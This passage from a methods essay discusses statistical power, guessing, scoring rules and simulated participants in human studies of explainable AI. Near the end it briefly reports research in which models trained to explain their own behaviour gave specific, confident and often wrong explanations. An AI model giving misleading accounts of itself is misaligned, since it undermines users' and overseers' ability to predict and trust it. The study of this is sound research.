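Researchers often take the expected difference from an earlier study, and Ma and colleagues provide such figures for users of their framework. In their study, about 30 people per condition each made 20 decisions, judging either whether a borrower was a good credit risk (the German Credit dataset) or whether a released prisoner would reoffend (RCDV). Each task had six conditions: no AI, an AI prediction alone, and a prediction with one of four types of explanation. From the observed accuracies, they calculated that an ANOVA would need 154 participants for German Credit and 22,395 for RCDV to reach 80 percent power. They do not say whether these are totals or numbers per condition.

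In Ma and colleagues' results, the standard error of the accuracy was about 2 points in every condition of both tasks. This suggests that RCDV is not much noisier than German Credit, although they conclude that it is. The gaps between conditions were smaller on RCDV, where accuracy ranged from 53 to 58 percent, compared with 50 to 76 percent on German Credit. The spread of the averages was nearly five times as large on German Credit, so with equal noise RCDV should need about 23 times as many people. The published figures differ by a factor of 145, which the paper does not explain.

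Neither figure is a good basis for planning. The standard error on RCDV was about 2 points, so six equally good conditions would have differed by about as much as these six did. The true differences could be zero, in which case no sample would be large enough, or several points, in which case far fewer than 22,395 people might be enough. The German Credit figure is for detecting any difference among the six conditions, and people without AI help scored much lower than people with the best explanations. The two best explanations were only 2.1 points apart, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 6,700 independent answers per condition, or 336 people with 20 questions each.

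Such calculations are unstable when the expected gap comes from a small pilot. Suppose learning in the robot study is all or nothing, so that detecting the true gap of 15 points takes 88 people per condition. In a pilot with 20 people per condition, the observed gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so about two thirds of pilots will find a gap between 4 and 26 points. A researcher who trusts a gap of 26 points will recruit about 29 people per condition. One who trusts a gap of 4 will conclude that the study needs more than 1,200 per condition, and will be less likely to run it.

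Calculating a study's power from its own result is no better, because this "observed power" only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to about 50 percent power, and a larger p-value to less, so every non-significant study looks underpowered. It is more useful to calculate which differences the study could have detected given its sample size and the spread of its data, as was done for Pafla and colleagues above. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for an experiment with 38 people in three conditions. The experiment had 80 percent power only for differences of at least 0.86 standard deviations for one hypothesis and 1.12 for another, so it might have missed even a substantial benefit.

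When planning a study, it is better to start from the smallest difference that would matter to someone choosing an explanation. If an explanation is worth providing only when it raises the knowing share by at least 20 points, the researcher can plan for a difference in raw accuracy of 15 points with four answer options, or 10 points with two. A pilot is still useful for estimating the spread of scores.

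### What ten to twenty people can establish

A small study can show that participants were not all guessing. If 15 people answer ten four-option questions each, the study has about 80 percent power to show this when their true average is 37 percent, which is roughly what they would score if they knew only about 15 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. The test compares their scores with uniform guessing, so a group whose guessing habits happen to favor the correct options could also pass.

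A single participant can show that something is possible. Someone who guesses uniformly gets all ten questions right about once in a million attempts, so one perfect score is strong evidence that this person could predict the robot. Failure by a few participants is much weaker evidence that something is impossible. If none of 15 people understand an explanation, the share of users who would understand it could still be as high as 18 percent.

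A small study is also likely to reveal common problems. If one user in five misreads a heatmap's colours, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten participants will do so.

Comparing two explanations is harder, but a within-participant design can help a good deal. If ten people see explanation A, ten others see explanation B and everyone answers 20 questions, the study can detect a difference of about 25 points, assuming a correlation of 0.1. If all 20 people instead answer ten questions with each explanation, it can detect about 14 points, provided that people who do well with one explanation tend to do equally well with the other. Without that tendency, the figure is about 20 points. Both within-participant figures assume that people do not carry over what they learned from the first explanation to the second.

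*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, and only six of them listed sample size as a limitation.

### Stopping early and planning for precision

A researcher who is unsure how large an effect to expect can use a **sequential design**, which means recruiting in stages, testing the data at points chosen in advance, and stopping if the difference is already clear. Each test needs a stricter threshold than 0.05, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at 0.05 after each fifth of the data would produce a false positive in about 14 percent of studies.

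If the data are tested twice, halfway and at the end, a threshold of 0.0294 for each test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. The robot study would then need at most 37 people per condition instead of 33. If the true gap is 15 points, the study has about a 46 percent chance of stopping halfway, so it needs only about 28 people per condition on average. If there is no difference, it will almost always run to the end and need slightly more people than a fixed design. A study that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect, because it stops when the observed gap happens to be large.

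Researchers can also check the spread of scores halfway through a study, without comparing the conditions, and recruit more people if the spread is larger than planned. This has little effect on the rate of false positives and would have suited the heatmap experiment. Replacing participants who fail an attention check is also harmless, as long as the rule is the same for every condition and does not depend on the results. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* replaced such participants until it had enough valid ones.

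A study can have enough power to detect an effect and still estimate its size imprecisely. With 33 people per condition, the robot study's 95 percent confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the observed difference in raw accuracy, and about 14 points either side of the difference in knowing share. If the observed difference in knowing share is 20 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34. A 6-point gain might not be enough to justify providing explanation A, though a 34-point gain certainly would be.

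Researchers who want to know the size can choose the width of the interval first. To get a margin of error of h on the difference in raw accuracy, each condition needs

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / h²

independent answers. For a margin of 10 points in knowing share, h is 10 points with free responses, 7.5 with four options and 5 with two. With ten questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 30, 64 and 132 people per condition.

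## Tasks and measures that leave less room for guessing

Instead of recruiting more people, researchers can change the task so that fewer guesses succeed, or change the scoring so that luck matters less. Each change has drawbacks.

| Design choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More answer options | Fewer guesses succeed | Credible wrong options are hard to write and take time to read |
| Free responses | Very few guesses succeed | Scoring takes longer, and scorers can disagree |
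| Asking for the reason too | Exposes some lucky answers | Fails people who can predict the AI but can't say how |
| A "don't know" option | Fewer guesses in the data | Scores depend on how willing people are to answer |
| Confidence with a proper scoring rule | Honest guessers score the same whether or not they are lucky | People have to understand the rule and judge their own confidence well |
| Piloting the questions | Fewer questions that can't show a difference | Takes extra participants, and the results don't cover the dropped questions |

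### More options and free responses

Adding answer options lowers the chance level only if the new options seem plausible to participants who don't know the answer. Suppose a question about the delivery robot offers eight routes, but five obviously lead to the wrong part of the building. Participants who guess will choose among the other three and be right 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the question had offered four plausible routes.

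Ideas that someone took seriously and then disproved can serve as credible wrong options. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI investigator look for the causes of odd behaviour in language models by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The test questions are about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The edits that made no difference are plausible because the investigator had judged them worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues also left out edits with middling effects, for which the right answer would have been debatable.

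Free responses make lucky guesses rare, unless one answer is very common. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict in its own words how other models would answer questions about a Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models could reply that there was no answer. A predictor that always wrote "no answer" would therefore have been right whenever a model gave that reply.

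Hong and Roth scored the predictions by exact match and by word overlap. If the right answer is "El Temür" and someone writes "El Temür with poison", exact match scoring gives no credit. The overlap score is 67 percent, because it combines the share of the written words that are right (half) with the share of the right words that were written (all). Partial credit is fairer to people who are nearly right, but it also rewards common words that anyone might guess.

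### Reasons and "don't know" answers

If participants choose among four answers and then among four reasons, someone who guesses uniformly gets both right only one time in 16. But in the study by Baer and colleagues, 11 of the 23 people who predicted the AI well with fully correct heatmaps did not name the right rule, so requiring both would have failed them.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to give reasons for their predictions in their own words. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation. They had to choose yes or no every time, but the instructions told anyone who had no idea to give the lowest confidence rating and write that they had guessed. This way of identifying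 guesses takes little effort, but it misses people who don't realise that they are guessing.

A sensible-sounding reason does not prove understanding either. One participant wrote that the model would judge police officers to be in danger because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth use this answer to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to a wrong prediction.

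Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, with the option to decline. In one test, the weaker model attempted 57 percent of the questions without an explanation and 91 percent with one. Declined questions counted as wrong, so its accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 percent. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69 to 85 percent, half the reported gain.

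A "don't know" option can make an explanation look useful when the explanation mainly makes people more willing to answer. Researchers can avoid this by giving "don't know" the same credit that a blind guess would earn on average, such as a quarter of a point on a question with four possible answers. They should also report how often people in each condition chose "don't know".

### Scoring confidence

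A **proper scoring rule** gives people the highest expected score when they report their true confidence. For a question with two options, one such rule is

score = 1 − (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that the participant gave to the option that turned out to be right. Someone who is certain scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Someone who has no idea and says 50 percent scores 0.75 either way, so luck makes no difference. A participant who is 60 percent sure averages 0.76 by saying so and only 0.60 by claiming to be certain.

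In the know-or-guess model, asking people how confident they are could greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If everyone reported 100 percent confidence when they knew the answer and 50 percent when they didn't, a two-option question would be as informative as a free response. Distinguishing a condition where 40 percent know the answer from one where 20 percent do would then take 79 independent answers per condition instead of 353.

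Real participants are less well calibrated. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Even with 700 independent answers in each round, the 95 percent interval for that change in accuracy would run from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. The participants did not give probabilities, but if a rating of 1 had meant 50 percent, a rating of 5 had meant 100 percent, and everyone had always given the average rating, their score under this rule would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.68. Both scores are below the 0.75 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent.

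A researcher who used only this score would conclude that the explanations did harm. That would be fair if overconfidence is harmful in practice, but not if the aim is to measure what people know, so it is best to report accuracy as well.

### Questions that everyone solves or fails

A question that everyone solves can't show which explanation is better, but it mostly just wastes time. A question on which everyone guesses is worse, because it adds random variation to the scores without adding any difference between the explanations. Suppose the robot study has five questions, with true accuracies of 55 percent for explanation A and 40 percent for explanation B. If all answers are independent, the study needs about 34 people per condition for 80 percent power. Adding five questions that everyone solves leaves this number unchanged, because everyone's score rises by the same five points. Adding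 five four-option questions on which everyone guesses raises it to about 60.

A pilot can identify questions that are too easy, which nearly everyone solves without an explanation, and questions that are too hard, on which people still guess after seeing the best explanation available. The pilot should test questions both with and without explanations, since the questions people fail without one may be those an explanation would help with. Researchers should not favor questions on which explanation A did well in the pilot, because luck would then influence the choice.

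In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36 percent for one type of follow-up question to 82 percent for the easiest type, which changed a single word of degree, such as "all" to "some". When a follow-up was close to the original question, many participants expected the model to repeat its first answer, so the explanation could add little.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes a pilot with simulated participants. A language model answers the draft questions in the role of people from different demographic groups, and the researcher reads its reasoning to check whether it interpreted the questions as intended. This can reveal ambiguous questions before the researcher pays participants. The pilot is less suited to measuring how hard the questions are for people.

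### Counting steps instead of right answers

When a best-path task is scored only as right or wrong, a route one step too long counts the same as a route fifty steps too long. Graded outcomes, such as the number of steps or the extra travel time, distinguish between the two.

Zhou and colleagues counted steps in their maze study. Participants searched 24 maps for hidden treasure, seeing only the area around their position. Fifty people had no directions, and another 150 received one set for each map, written by someone who had seen the whole map. The researchers had sorted these directions into good, medium and bad with a computer model, in which a language model turned the words into guidance for a simulated agent. Directions scored well if the agent reached the treasure reliably, by a short path and without reinterpreting them often. Each of the 150 people got equal numbers of all three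 kinds.

Directions shortened the path by an average of 7.7 steps, with a 95 percent interval from 6.1 to 9.1. Going from bad to medium directions, or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 steps (3.0 to 4.3). By these estimates, bad directions saved about 4 steps and good ones about 11.

Path length has no chance level like 1/k. A program that moves at random would provide a baseline, but far too low a standard, because people without directions still explore sensibly. The average of a no-explanation group on the same maps is a better replacement for chance, and the shortest possible path replaces the perfect score. The share of the possible improvement is then

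(steps without explanation − steps with explanation) / (steps without explanation − shortest path).

If the shortest path is 20 steps, and people take 32 without an explanation and 26 with one, the explanation produced half of the possible improvement.

This works only if the no-explanation group is comparable. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs in a separate experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the 7.7-step gap. Those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and they cannot explain the differences between good and bad directions, because the same people followed both. The benefit also varied from map to map. The analysis of quality accounted for some maps being harder than others, but apparently not for good directions helping more on some maps, so its interval may be too narrow for new maps.

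The choice of graded outcome also matters. People with directions took fewer steps but averaged 13.5 minutes for the whole experiment, compared with 10.9 minutes for people without them. The difference is about six seconds per map, which may be the time it took to read the directions. Time might be a better measure for an app meant for people in a hurry.

Counting steps does not eliminate luck, since someone without directions may happen to walk straight towards the treasure. A few people who get badly lost can also distort the average, so researchers should decide before the study how to treat very long paths.

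Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could act on directions, which is different from understanding an AI. To test understanding in the robot study, the researcher could ask participants to draw the route they expect the robot to take, then measure how much of it overlaps with the real one. Someone who always draws the shortest route would often get a high overlap, so this measure would need a no-explanation control as well.

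### Language models as stand-in participants

Language models can answer thousands of study questions at little cost. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies of explanations and gave them to 14 models. They compared the ranking of the explanations rather than the scores, because a model can mispredict how well people do and still correctly predict which explanation works best.

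In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve an AI system using one of three types of explanation. The rankings from 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, and for five models the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because three explanations can be ranked in only six ways. A random ranking would match the human one exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human ranking as fixed, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human results.

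They show that the models are sure to rank two explanations correctly if their errors on the two differ by less than the human scores do. In another of the five studies, people scored 63.6 percent after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 percent after causal ones. A model that overestimated the causal score by 3 points relative to the counterfactual score would reverse this order. Language models are therefore least reliable for small differences, which also need the largest human samples.

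Hong and Roth compared people's predictions with those of two language models. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the same yes/no prediction as people 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. The stronger model, GPT-4.1, agreed with people only about 57 percent of the time in both rounds, based on averages over question types. Two coin flips would match 50 percent of the time. Explanations also raised the models' accuracy much more, by about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one, compared with 2 points for people, partly because only the models could decline to answer. Both models are now old, but a newer model that predicts AI behaviour more accurately would not necessarily make the same mistakes as people.

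### Why simulated studies still need a control

Simulated participants, like people, can often predict an AI's behaviour without any explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave five language models a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. The five ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and none predicted better with the other model's own explanation than with the transcript alone. This held for both models whose explanations were tested.

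Without the control, the explanations might have looked useful. In a related test in the same paper, Opus 4.8 read only the transcript and gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations do help. They tested 18 models on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. When five other language models saw a model's explanation of one answer, their accuracy at predicting its answer for a similar case rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the room for improvement above the no-explanation score, as in Abbott's formula, and get 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because short, structured profiles are easier to explain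 than odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. They report the plain gain for their own tests because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, and because nobody knows the best achievable score.

An explanation can raise accuracy above the control without containing any information about the particular AI. In Hong and Roth's free-response study, a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about that model by 24.0 points. It also raised accuracy for two other models by 18.2 points on average, probably because it contained useful information about the passage. To isolate what an explanation reveals about one model, researchers also need a control that uses an explanation from a different model. Mayne and colleagues included this control and found that a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given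 the same answer.

### Why more simulated answers do not settle what people understand

More simulated answers give a more precise estimate of what the language model would answer, which may differ from what people would answer. Suppose people would get 52 percent of a set of questions right and the model gets 60 percent. With 100 simulated answers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent and includes the human score. With 10,000, it runs from 59 to 61 percent and excludes it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes using human data to limit the number of simulated answers, so that the intervals stay wide enough to cover human values at the intended rate.

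As Kenny and colleagues point out, repeated answers from one model also do not reproduce the differences between people. In the heatmap study, a thousand answers from the same model could match a group's average score without showing that some people probably learned a lot and others almost nothing.

A large simulated sample can also turn a small quirk of the model into a significant result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews comparisons between people and language models. Up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant with people were significant in the simulations, depending on the model. Some of these effects may be real, and the human studies were too small to detect them, but the review also reports that language models overestimate the size of human effects. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that simulated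 answers change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format, so they can have their own response bias.

The result can even reverse depending on which model is used as the simulator. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the new explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A researcher using only one simulator could have concluded that the training worked or that it did harm, depending on the simulator, and collecting more answers from it would only have made that conclusion look more certain. Researchers would have to give the same test to people to find out which simulators, if any, resemble them.
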